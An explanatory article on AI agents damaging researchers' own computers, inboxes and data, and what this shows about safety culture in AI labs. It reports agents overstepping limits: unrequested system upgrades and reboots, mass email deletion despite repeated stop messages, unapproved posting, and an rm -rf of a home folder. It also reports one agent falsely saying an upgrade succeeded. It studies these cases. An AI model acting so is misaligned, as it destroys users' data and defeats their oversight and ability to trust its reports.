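# What AI researchers' own mishaps with agents show about safety culture in AI laboratories

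## AI agents, everyday testing and the idea of safety culture

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or an email account, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. People who build and study AI use agents to write code, run experiments and sort their mail. Since 2024, several have publicly described an agent wrecking their own computer, inbox or files, and some AI laboratories have had similar accidents internally. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk in practice. Whether these accidents are evidence about safety culture depends partly on how agents work and partly on what would count as evidence of a culture.

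### How an agent acts

Agents run in a loop. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. A program called the harness combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

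The model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into action with powers close to the user's own. Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent of Codex, can run any command that the user could run from the terminal, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. What the tool calls change on the machine often matters more than the closing message, and a user who reads only that message learns about a deletion after it has happened.

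The prompt grows during a session, but every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call. When a long session nears the limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter summary, a step called context compaction. In Claude Code the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may drop out. A user might type "Ask me before you delete anything" at the start of a session and still need the agent to follow it three hours later. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a project file that the harness loads into every session.

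A permission mode is a setting that determines which actions an agent may take without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code, four of which matter most here.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
| :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, plus common file commands (including deletion) inside the working folder |
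| Auto | Nearly everything, with a second model checking the riskier actions |
| Bypass permissions | Everything, apart from a handful of exceptions |

Codex's counterpart to the bottom row is a setting OpenAI calls full access, which has no approval prompts and no sandbox. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach.

Manual mode is less safe than it looks because users tire of approving prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the prompts they see. Most of what an agent proposes is harmless, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. But a user who has approved a dozen requests in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. The company built auto mode to address it, and current versions of Claude Code start in that mode by default in the terminal and in the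 code editor VS Code, so another model usually reviews risky commands there.

Compaction can weaken this review too. If a user writes "don't push", the checking model treats this as a reason to block any attempt to send code to the shared repository. But it rereads the conversation at each check, so the boundary is lost if compaction removes the message. Anthropic recommends that users who want a hard guarantee write a deny rule into their settings, where it holds in every mode.

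This matters more for commands that are hard to undo. On Mac and Linux computers, `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything beneath it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the trash. Claude Code has an undo feature that takes snapshots of files before the agent changes them, but it covers only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools, not those made by commands at the command line. Rewinding doesn't bring back a deleted folder either, according to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, and no snapshot on a laptop can reverse a change to a remote database. Programmers usually rely on version control to recover lost work, but it often keeps its history in a hidden subfolder of the project, so deleting the project deletes the local history too. Recovery then depends on having a backup or a copy on another machine.

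Even in bypass mode, Claude Code stops to ask before removing the user's home folder or the root of the disk. It also stops at commands like `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`. This command empties the folder named by the variable `DIR`, but if `DIR` is blank, it starts deleting from the root.

### Tests, dogfooding and private use

A developer can learn how a model behaves by testing it, by having staff work with it, or by hearing what happened when someone used it at home. These methods differ in who picks the task, who sees the result, and whether anyone counts the sessions where nothing went wrong.

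A formal evaluation is a planned test with set tasks and defined scoring, usually run before release. The developer reports the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Testers know how many trials they ran and can repeat them on the next model, but a test covers only what someone thought to include. One of the test sets Anthropic used to evaluate the checking model behind auto mode consisted of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

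Dogfooding means that a company's staff use its own product in their daily work, often before release. The tasks are real, but the company still controls the conditions. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI keeps Codex inside a sandbox, blocks network destinations that it doesn't want the agent to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A company can also keep records of how its staff use the product. Anthropic took 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' sessions to measure how often the checking model would interfere with harmless work. From other sessions it collected 52 overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. Dogfooding reveals such unscripted behaviour slowly, because each example requires a model to attempt something dangerous in real work and a person to catch and label it.

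In private use, a researcher runs an agent on their own accounts or files, for example by connecting it to a personal inbox at the weekend. The researcher chooses the tool (perhaps a competitor's), the permission mode and how much is at risk. Nobody logs the uneventful sessions, so when something goes badly wrong, the failure rate is unknown and could be one session in fifty or one in fifty thousand. The employer learns of the failure only if the researcher mentions it. However, private use exposes agents to years of messy, irreplaceable material that test environments rarely contain. It can also overlap with dogfooding, since an employee can use the company's own agent on private files.

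### Mishap, near miss, incident

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by agents, and three of its entries serve to fix the vocabulary.

A mishap is an unintended harmful or nearly harmful action by an agent during ordinary use, with no attacker involved. In one entry, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from the remote copy of a code repository.

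A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or late intervention. Another agent tried to run migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a live production database. Anthropic mentions only the attempt, which was a near miss if it went no further.

An incident is an event that an organisation has formally recorded or must report, whatever its cause. In one case, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token, which works much like a password, to an internal computing cluster. The company would want to record this even if nobody had misused the token.

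Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, which it distinguishes from honest mistakes. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test one. The two need different remedies, because better information about the agent's surroundings would prevent many honest mistakes, while an overeager agent may already have all the information it needs and lack only the authority to act.

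### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in 1986 in its report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl accident. The group expanded on the idea in 1988 but did not define it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4, defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, as an overriding priority, nuclear plant safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". By 2016, according to ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), the IAEA was using a broader definition covering protection and safety in general.

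INSAG recognised that every organisation would say it does all this already, so it looked for outward signs of the attitudes, and INSAG-4 ends with a long list of questions to help find them. Several would apply to an AI laboratory almost unchanged, such as whether staff follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method is available, and whether they can, and do, report errors that they corrected at once or that had no visible effect. INSAG also asks whether research organisations have a mechanism for reporting new information that may invalidate an earlier safety analysis. In an AI laboratory, the earlier analysis would be the system card, and the new information might be a mishap that contradicts it.

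The group also said that managers should treat errors mainly as experience to learn from and keep discipline for gross negligence or repeated failings. They should never discipline people in a way that encourages them to hide errors.

### Reason's components, and what they would look like in a laboratory

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, thought the nuclear definition too thin. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) called it a "motherhood" statement, one that specifies an ideal without the means of achieving it, and preferred to list components that managers could build. To argue that safety culture matters, he used the example of airlines, which fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. In 1995, a passenger's risk of being on a flight with a fatal accident still varied between carriers by a factor of 42. Reason granted that national and company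 resources play a part, but thought differences in safety culture probably explain most of the variation. He inferred this from the industry's uniformity in other respects and did not measure it.

Reason's central term is an informed culture, in which the people who run a system have current knowledge of the human, technical and organisational factors that make it safe or unsafe. For practical purposes he equated this with safety culture. In a laboratory, the evidence for it would be somebody whose job is to know how many staff run agents in bypass mode, what went wrong last month and what nearly went wrong. Reason would also ask how many layers of management separate that person from the chief executive, and how large that person's budget is. If leaders first heard of a mishap from social media, that would be evidence against an informed culture.

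Such knowledge depends on a reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their own errors and near misses. The best evidence of this culture in a laboratory's log would be reports of incidents that caused no loss and that nobody else would have known about. The number of reports is hard to interpret, because a rise may mean more accidents or greater willingness to report them. Reporting does not reduce accidents by itself. Reason cites a Swedish workplace study in which a reporting scheme brought in more suggestions for improvement but did not significantly reduce the accident rate. After workers were trained to recognise critical incidents, the severity of injuries fell by 56%, but accidents were just as frequent.

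People report their errors only if they expect fair treatment, which requires a just culture, where everyone understands the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Reason borrows a test from Neil Johnston, a writer on aviation safety: would a comparably qualified person have acted differently in the same situation? If the answer is probably no, blame serves no purpose. When an engineer approves one destructive command after a long run of harmless ones, most colleagues might well have done the same, given the 93% acceptance rate. Someone who dismisses the warning and starts bypass mode on a laptop that holds the only copy of their data has a weaker defence, unless everyone in the office does the same. In that case the test clears the individual, and the problem lies with the organisation. Direct evidence of a just culture would be a written rule on where the line falls and a record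 of people reporting their own errors without being penalised.

In a flexible culture, authority can pass to whoever has the expertise when events speed up, and return afterwards. Reason's examples are aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, where experienced staff take over from their formal superiors at busy moments. In an AI laboratory with such a culture, an engineer on duty could halt an agent or withdraw its access without waiting for an executive, and there would be occasions when someone had done so.

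The last component is a learning culture, which means the competence to draw the right conclusions and the will to act on them. Reason thought this the easiest component to design and the hardest to make work, because there is always something more pressing to do. Evidence of a learning culture would be dated records showing that a mishap led to a changed default or a new test, and that someone later checked whether the same thing had happened again. Anthropic's account of auto mode provides part of this evidence, since several of the actions that Anthropic designed the checking model to block come from the company's own log.

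A laboratory could have every component of a safety culture and still lack the culture itself, as Reason warned. He added that anyone convinced that their organisation has a good safety culture is "almost certainly mistaken". His components are also features of organisations, whereas many of the best-known mishaps happened to individuals using their own accounts on their own time.

### Three views of the mishaps

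On one view, the mishaps show that safety habits in the field are weak, because people who know the risks better than almost anyone still give agents unrestricted access to things they can't do without, and each near miss makes the practice feel more normal.

Another interpretation is that the field is learning in the open, and that researchers who publish their embarrassing failures help others in AI learn from them, roughly as pilots' confidential reports do in aviation.

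Sceptics of both hold that anecdotes provide little evidence about culture, because a few memorable stories cannot show how an organisation treats risk when the number of uneventful sessions is unknown.

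## The documented cases

This section includes only cases in which the person affected builds, tests or studies AI, and for which there is a first-hand account or an internal report. Four cases qualify. The people affected had good reason to know how agents fail. These criteria exclude most accidents that ordinary users have described online, including some expensive ones. The evidence for the four cases ranges from a command-by-command log to press reports about an event inside a company.

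### A desktop that stopped booting (September 2024)

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. In September 2024 he wanted to log in to his desktop computer from his laptop, but he didn't know the desktop's address on the local network. He gave the job to an agent he had written, a few hundred lines of Python that ran Claude's commands on the laptop and fed the output back to the model. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* reprints these details from a report by The Register. Shlegeris also posted the session log, *agent_log.txt* (2024), under the username bshlgrs, so outsiders can retrace much of what the agent did.

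He asked the agent to connect over SSH, a standard way of logging in to another machine, to the computer on his network that accepted SSH connections. His standing instructions were much longer and pushed the agent to keep going. He told it that "if there's a way to continue without user assistance, just continue". It had to ask before emailing people, but he told it "you don't need to ask before installing software". He also told it to put a command in every message unless it had to wait for the user, so its loop had few occasions to end.

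The agent could use SSH keys on the laptop to log in to the desktop without a password, then run administrator commands from Shlegeris's account there, also without a password. The harness had no approval step.

The agent first logged in to the wrong machine. After Shlegeris corrected it, it scanned the network, found the desktop and logged in at about 18:52 on 29 September. Shlegeris told The Register that he had expected it to "find the desktop computer, then stop". Instead it ran a dozen more commands in roughly a minute. It checked the disk space and memory, read the system log, started a test program and listed the available software updates. The desktop's welcome message had shown that 227 updates were available, which may have steered the model towards maintenance. After checking that nobody else was using the machine, the agent wrote that it seemed "safe to proceed" and began upgrading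 268 packages, including a new version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

The harness allowed each command 15 seconds, but the upgrade needed far longer and kept running after the limit passed. The agent then launched a second upgrade in the background while the first was still running, and wrote a small script to monitor progress.

The damage probably began with a reboot that the agent had warned against. Just before 19:00, it wrote that the upgrade was at a critical stage and should finish undisturbed. It also gave a command for rebooting later, with the warning to "only run this command after you're certain the upgrade has completed". The harness seems to have run the command immediately, because it executed anything between the right markers, even when the agent had included instructions for a human to wait. Shlegeris's log doesn't record the reboot directly, but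 the agent's next attempt to connect failed, and when the desktop came back at 19:01, it had been running for one minute.

A reboot at that moment would have interrupted the installation of the new kernel, which fits what happened next. The desktop restarted on its old kernel, and the new one was missing from the list of fully installed packages, but the agent wrote that the upgrade had succeeded. It then noticed that the boot menu lacked the new kernel and regenerated the menu to include it. The output showed a matching initrd for each older kernel but none for the new one. An initrd is a small temporary file system that Ubuntu normally loads before it can read the main disk. The agent treated the output as a success and rebooted the desktop, which would now have tried to start the new kernel by default. The machine never responded again, and the agent eventually recommended that someone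 check it in person.

Shlegeris had meanwhile walked away and forgotten about the agent. In a post on X, reprinted in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot*, he wrote that he returned ten minutes later and saw that the agent had upgraded the system and edited the boot configuration. He added, "At this point I was amused enough to just let it continue." On this account, he was probably back before the final reboot, while the desktop still worked, and could have stopped the agent from his keyboard. But he believed the agent's report that the upgrade had succeeded, so he had no obvious reason to think another reboot would be dangerous.

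Shlegeris lost the use of his desktop, perhaps only temporarily. Nothing suggests that the agent deleted his files, and the older kernels were still on the disk, so someone at the machine could probably have started it with one of them. It is unclear whether Shlegeris repaired it that way.

### An inbox and a lost instruction (February 2026)

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's division for advanced AI. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. In early 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a Mac mini and messaged from her phone. The agent had managed a test inbox well for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

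Yue then gave the agent her real inbox and asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost this instruction in the process. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced her posts on his weblog and described the screenshot she published (Willison, 2026).

The test inbox was small, so it had presumably never filled the context window, and weeks of good behaviour there could not have shown whether the instruction would survive compaction. Yue's own explanation is that compaction dropped the instruction. The screenshot is consistent with this, since it shows the agent working to clear old mail as if nobody had told it to wait, but it cannot show what the summary contained.

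The agent labelled one of its commands, meant to trash every inbox message from before 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep, a "nuclear option". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its comments was "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the agent's processes there, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*.

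The lost instruction explains why the deletion started, but not why Yue's messages failed to stop it. She sent them while the deletion was under way, so the compaction that removed her original instruction could not have removed them. The fault may have been in the harness, if OpenClaw held new messages until the agent finished its current run. Or the model may have received the messages and continued anyway. The screenshot is consistent with both explanations. The agent later acknowledged that it had violated her instructions and apologised, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, since a model can apologise once someone points out an error, whatever caused it.

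The agent needed only to read the mail to suggest what to delete, but its connection to Yue's Gmail account also let it trash messages. The only safeguard against that was a sentence in the conversation. With a read-only connection, the same lapse would have caused, at worst, a failed command.

Particle.news reports that Yue lost hundreds of emails. The commands in the screenshot refer to trashing messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so she could probably have restored most of the emails. It is unclear how many she restored.

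### A forum post at Meta (March 2026)

About a month later, Meta had an accident with one of its own agents. The Information, a technology news site, reported it first, and Meta confirmed it to The Guardian (2026). None of the staff involved has given a detailed public account, so the evidence is what journalists learned about an internal report and what Meta's spokespeople added.

An employee posted a question about an engineering problem on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent was supposed to help the colleague answer, but it posted its reply directly to the forum without showing the colleague a draft, according to the trade site Techzine. The advice was wrong, and the employee who had asked the question followed it. The resulting changes gave engineers access to large amounts of company and user data that they were not authorised to see.

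The exposure lasted about two hours. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports slightly less, and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports slightly more. Meta rated the event Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale.

Unlike Shlegeris's agent, this one did not change any computer's settings. According to the summary in Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1*, a Meta spokesperson said that the agent did nothing technical beyond posting inaccurate guidance, and that the exposure came from changes people made afterwards. Meta also told The Guardian that a human could have given bad advice too. This is true, and the post was labelled as AI-generated, so the employee had some warning. But the colleague who consulted the agent was the natural person to check its answer, and the agent posted it before the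 colleague could do so. It is unknown whether the colleague would have caught the error in a draft.

A more important unknown is whether the agent's settings allowed it to post without approval. If they did, somebody had configured the tool badly or judged the risk acceptable. If the settings required approval, a control failed that other users of the tool were also relying on. The public accounts agree that nobody approved the post, which is consistent with both possibilities.

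It is also unclear who noticed the exposure, how they ended it, what the advice was, and how many engineers could have reached the data. The internal report cited other contributing issues, according to Particle.news' *Meta Confirms 'Sev 1' Incident*, so the agent's post was only part of the cause. The same summary reports no evidence of misuse and adds that this may have been luck. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data. For the people whose data was involved, the event looks like a near miss, although Meta recorded it as a serious incident.

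### A home folder on a Mac (July 2026)

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Matt Shumer as an investor and the chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quoted him among the people who had already tried them. He called GPT-5.6 "an amazing model" but had found Anthropic's Fable better at almost every task he tested. The next day GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the new family, deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder.

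Shumer was running Codex in Ultra, a highly autonomous mode, for a cleanup task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a review sub-agent, which handles part of a larger job, ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, a command that deletes the user's entire home folder. Shumer stopped the process part-way, but most of the files were already gone. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode. Codex therefore ran the command without asking him and without a sandbox.

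The error involved `$HOME`, an environment variable (a named value that programs can look up). `$HOME` holds the location of the user's home folder, in this case `/Users/mattsdevbox`. Before running a command that contains `$HOME`, the shell (the program that interprets commands) replaces the name with the location, a step programmers call expansion.

Many programs keep their settings and temporary data in the home folder. A coding agent that needs a clean environment for a test can therefore point `$HOME` at an empty temporary folder and delete that folder afterwards. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, traced the deletions to this technique in a statement that Willison (2026) reposted. The model tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder but, through what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake", deleted the real home folder.

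Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the command, but one line is enough to show how the mistake can happen:

`HOME=/tmp/scratch bash -c "run-tests; rm -rf $HOME"`

The line starts a second shell in which `$HOME` means the temporary folder `/tmp/scratch`. That shell is supposed to run some tests and then delete the folder. But its commands are in double quotation marks, so the first shell replaces `$HOME` with the path of the real home folder before the second one starts. On Shumer's Mac, the second shell would have received the command `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. With single quotation marks, the same line would have deleted only the temporary folder.

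An agent can make a similar mistake by changing `$HOME` in one command and relying on the change in the next. Some harnesses, including the one Shlegeris wrote, start a fresh shell for every command, so the change doesn't carry over.

Two safeguards available in Codex could have prevented the loss. A sandbox could have kept the command from reaching the home folder. Auto-review is designed to detect and block risky actions of this kind, as Sottiaux pointed out in remarks reported in Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. Both were off in most of the deletions that OpenAI investigated.

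Two developers described similar losses within days. Joey Kudish wrote that Sol finished his task and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested, in which a sub-agent given a wrong or incomplete path deleted files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups. Bruno Lemos lost data from a live production database after Sol "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Ticong identifies both men only as developers, so their cases fall outside the rule, but they help in judging Shumer's. Kudish's account makes it less likely that an unusual setup on Shumer's computer caused the error. Lemos's loss shows that `$HOME` can't explain everything that went wrong with Sol that week.

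Vaughan found that every reported deletion had occurred in full-access mode without a sandbox. Sottiaux said only that deletions were most common under those conditions. Neither said how many people had used full access without trouble.

OpenAI's tests had already shown that the model could take actions its user hadn't authorised, but Shumer's case looks more like what Anthropic calls an honest mistake, because the cleanup involved deleting something and the sub-agent chose the wrong target. Shumer wrote that he had lost "almost ALL" of the Mac's files. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, offered to help, but how much Shumer recovered is unclear.

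### Similar reports from later in 2026

In August, OpenAI changed Codex to verify the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). The closest later match to the four cases also occurred that month, with a competing model. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision", which suggests an error related to Shumer's. Anthropic's software had automatically switched the session to another model, Opus 4.8, beforehand, which may have contributed. The case is relevant because someone who tests deletion safeguards is arguably testing AI. But the headline identifies the victim only as a developer, and the mishap may have come from a deliberate experiment rather than ordinary use, so the comparison below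 excludes it.

A user of GPT-6 Sol, a successor to the model that deleted Shumer's files, described another case on the public page where Codex users report problems. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger put the cost at more than $10,000. (Systemd is the software that starts and manages the other programs on most Linux machines.) The account is first-hand, but a username and a business subscription are not enough to establish that lasertiger works on AI.

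### How the cases compare

None of the four agents is known to have broken through a security barrier. They used access that people had given them, which was usually more than the job required. An agent can find a computer's address without administrator rights on it, and can analyse a colleague's question without being able to post the answer. Shumer's case is less clear-cut because a cleanup agent must be able to delete some files, though it hardly needs permission to delete the whole home folder.

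The causes of these incidents differ more than their outcomes. Shlegeris's agent is the obvious example of overeagerness because nobody had asked it for an upgrade, but his standing instructions allowed it to install software without asking. It is therefore debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority or used authority he had forgotten granting. Yue had set a clear limit, but if her diagnosis is right, that limit was no longer in the prompt when the agent started deleting. Better judgement in the model might have helped Shlegeris, while Yue needed a limit that the software would enforce regardless of what was in the prompt.

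The size of the loss had little to do with how far the agent strayed from its task. Shlegeris's agent strayed furthest, but probably did damage that he could repair at the keyboard. Shumer's agent was working on a cleanup and may have caused the most lasting harm, because it used a command that leaves nothing to restore. Yue and Shumer both intervened while the deletion was still running, but lost data anyway.

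| Case | Access | Missing safeguard | Means of stopping | Recoverability |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Shlegeris, 2024 | Administrator rights on the desktop, with no approval step | A stopping point after login, and approval for upgrades and reboots | He could have halted the agent from his laptop but let it continue | Probably good, since older kernels remained on the disk |
| Yue, 2026 | Her real inbox, including the power to trash mail | Read-only access, or an enforced limit outside the conversation | Messages from her phone failed, and killing the processes on the Mac mini worked | Probably good for mail still in the trash |
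| Meta forum, 2026 | The ability to post on a staff forum | Effective approval before posting, and a check of the advice before anyone used it | Unclear, though the exposure ended after about two hours | Permissions are reversible, but a leak would not have been |
| Shumer, 2026 | Full access to his Mac | A sandbox, automatic review or a check on the deletion target | He stopped the process part-way | Poor without a backup |

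## The view that mishaps show weak safety habits

People who think safety habits in AI are weak point to accidents involving safety specialists. Yue, who works at Meta on making AI systems behave as people intend, relied on a typed instruction to protect her inbox. Shlegeris, who runs an organisation that studies how AI could go wrong, gave an agent administrator rights and no stopping point. If specialists skip basic precautions, people with less knowledge and tighter deadlines probably do too.

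Much of the commentary on Yue's case took this view. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* called it "not exactly reassuring" that someone in her position had made a beginner's mistakes. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, called the episode typical of a company known for moving fast and said it "hardly inspires confidence" about what comes next.

These remarks leave open why well-informed people would behave this way. The most developed answer comes from research on a spacecraft accident.

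### Normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights, though the design did not allow for any erosion. Because those shuttles had returned safely, engineers and managers studied the damage, judged it tolerable and kept flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (not the Vaughan who analysed the Codex deletions) called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the standard.

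Retellings of the Challenger disaster tend to simplify it. In the U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm*, the engineers worry about the cold and lose the argument because of schedule pressure and a history of successful launches. That happened just before the launch, but Diane Vaughan was more interested in the preceding years, when NASA had accepted the hazard through its ordinary reviews without anyone having to be reckless. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, she found the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank hit its wing. She partly blamed "structural secrecy", her term for poor communication between layers of NASA's administration, and partly blamed earlier decisions by politicians and NASA staff.

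Her theory is therefore about organisations. Applying it to AI requires identifying a standard, a repeated departure from it, and a group that has come to see the departure as normal.

### From the shuttle to coding agents

Programmers used the idea before agents existed. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* collects practices that seemed normal to a software company's staff but horrified outsiders, such as losing perhaps half of all new hires within a year.

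In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the concept of normalized deviance to agents. His standard is that a language model is an unreliable component, so ordinary software should check its output before anything acts on it. Companies depart from this standard by selling agents that act on unchecked output, while warning customers that the same agents might compromise their systems. Rehberger thinks this happens through a series of "temporary" shortcuts. Each one works, so teams stop questioning it and eventually forget why the guardrail was there. Competition speeds up this process.

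Rehberger cites agents that formatted hard drives or wiped a production database as early signs. But he worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. Mishaps matter to his argument mainly because an agent that can delete a home folder by accident can also delete it if an attacker tells it to.

In *2025*, his December 2025 review of the year, Simon Willison (2025) discussed the essay and offered himself as an example. He wrote that he runs agents without approval prompts "all the time", although he is well aware of the risks. He finds this tempting because an agent without the prompts "feels like a completely different product". He added that it had not harmed him yet, and he called that "the problem".

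About a week later, Willison (2026) forecast in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that coding agent security would suffer a "Challenger disaster" within a year. The worst version he could imagine was a worm that spreads from one programmer's machine to others through shared software packages. He conceded that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months and that it hasn't happened.

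This concession weakens the argument, because if a quiet year means people were lucky and a bad year means their luck ran out, no sequence of events could count against it. It can be tested only as a claim about behaviour, that people loosen their controls as they go through more sessions without incident, even though nothing has made the agents safer.

The evidence for that claim is mixed. Willison points out that some coding agents run on a company's servers, where they can safely work without approval prompts because there is no personal computer to damage. Anthropic's auto mode also removes most prompts, but it uses a second model in their place. Neither is a clear case of deviance, because another safeguard at least partly replaces the prompts. Shumer ran Codex with full access on a computer full of irreplaceable files, which is a much clearer case.

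### How near misses change behaviour

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, tested part of the psychology behind this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They argued that managers learn little from near misses because they count them as successes.

In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, volunteers ran a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on through a dust storm or wait. Everyone saw the same data on how often such storms caused failures. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group was more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley propose that near misses change how dangerous a situation feels, even when people's estimate of the odds stays the same.

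This resembles what Willison described, but the volunteers read about near misses in a simulation and had nothing of their own at stake. And most of Willison's uneventful sessions were probably not near misses, because the agent never attempted anything harmful.

Such sessions do provide some evidence. Suppose a user has run an agent 300 times without a loss. If the true failure rate were one in a hundred, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the user can fairly conclude that the rate is probably lower. But at a rate of one in a thousand, it would happen about 74% of the time, so the record doesn't rule out that rate. Even that risk is serious if a single failure would destroy the only copy of the user's work.

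The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, then failed on a large one. Similarly, NASA's earlier successful shuttle launches had all taken place in warmer weather than on the morning of the Challenger flight.

Near misses can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes and found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen take more risks afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. Yue compared her run to the Mac mini to defusing a bomb, which clearly fits the second interpretation. Shlegeris's amusement as his agent rewrote the boot configuration is closer to the first. So the experiments don't support the claim that every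 survived accident leads AI researchers to take more risks.

### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

The evidence so far comes from a few people and some laboratory volunteers. Anthropic's finding that users accept 93% of permission prompts covers far more people, and critics can use it to argue that human approval has become a formality.

The acceptance rate alone can't settle this, because it doesn't show how often people approve dangerous requests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, and two users each refuse 70 prompts, giving both an acceptance rate of 93%. The first reads every prompt and refuses all 10 dangerous ones, along with 60 others that seem unwise or unnecessary. The second has stopped reading and refuses at random, so on average this user blocks fewer than one of the 10 dangerous actions.

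Other details from Anthropic support this view a little. Many users had set up blanket rules that let the agent run any command or script without asking. These rules are good evidence of the drift Rehberger describes, since each one removes a safeguard to save a few clicks. Claude Code drops them when a user switches to auto mode, because otherwise the second model would never see the most dangerous commands.

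On the other hand, Anthropic's collection of 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. This suggests that at least some of the company's staff were still reading what they were asked to approve. Anthropic doesn't say how many actions were refused and how many were flagged later, so it is unclear how often the approval prompt stopped an action.

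A user with approval fatigue may still believe that every command deserves a proper look, and would be embarrassed to discover what they had let through. Under the normalisation of deviance, colleagues no longer hold that belief and see nothing to be embarrassed about. Fewer and better prompts could fix approval fatigue but might do nothing about normalisation.

### Crawford on accountability

Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, criticized technology companies at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. Crawford said that if Meta's head of AI safety was having problems with an agent, everyone should ask how developers test these systems and make them robust enough to trust. She also accused technology companies of a decade of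 "accountability laundering", in which a company responds to harm by saying that "the algorithm did it". According to Ahmed, she wants full transparency and an end-to-end audit that shows what went wrong and who is responsible.

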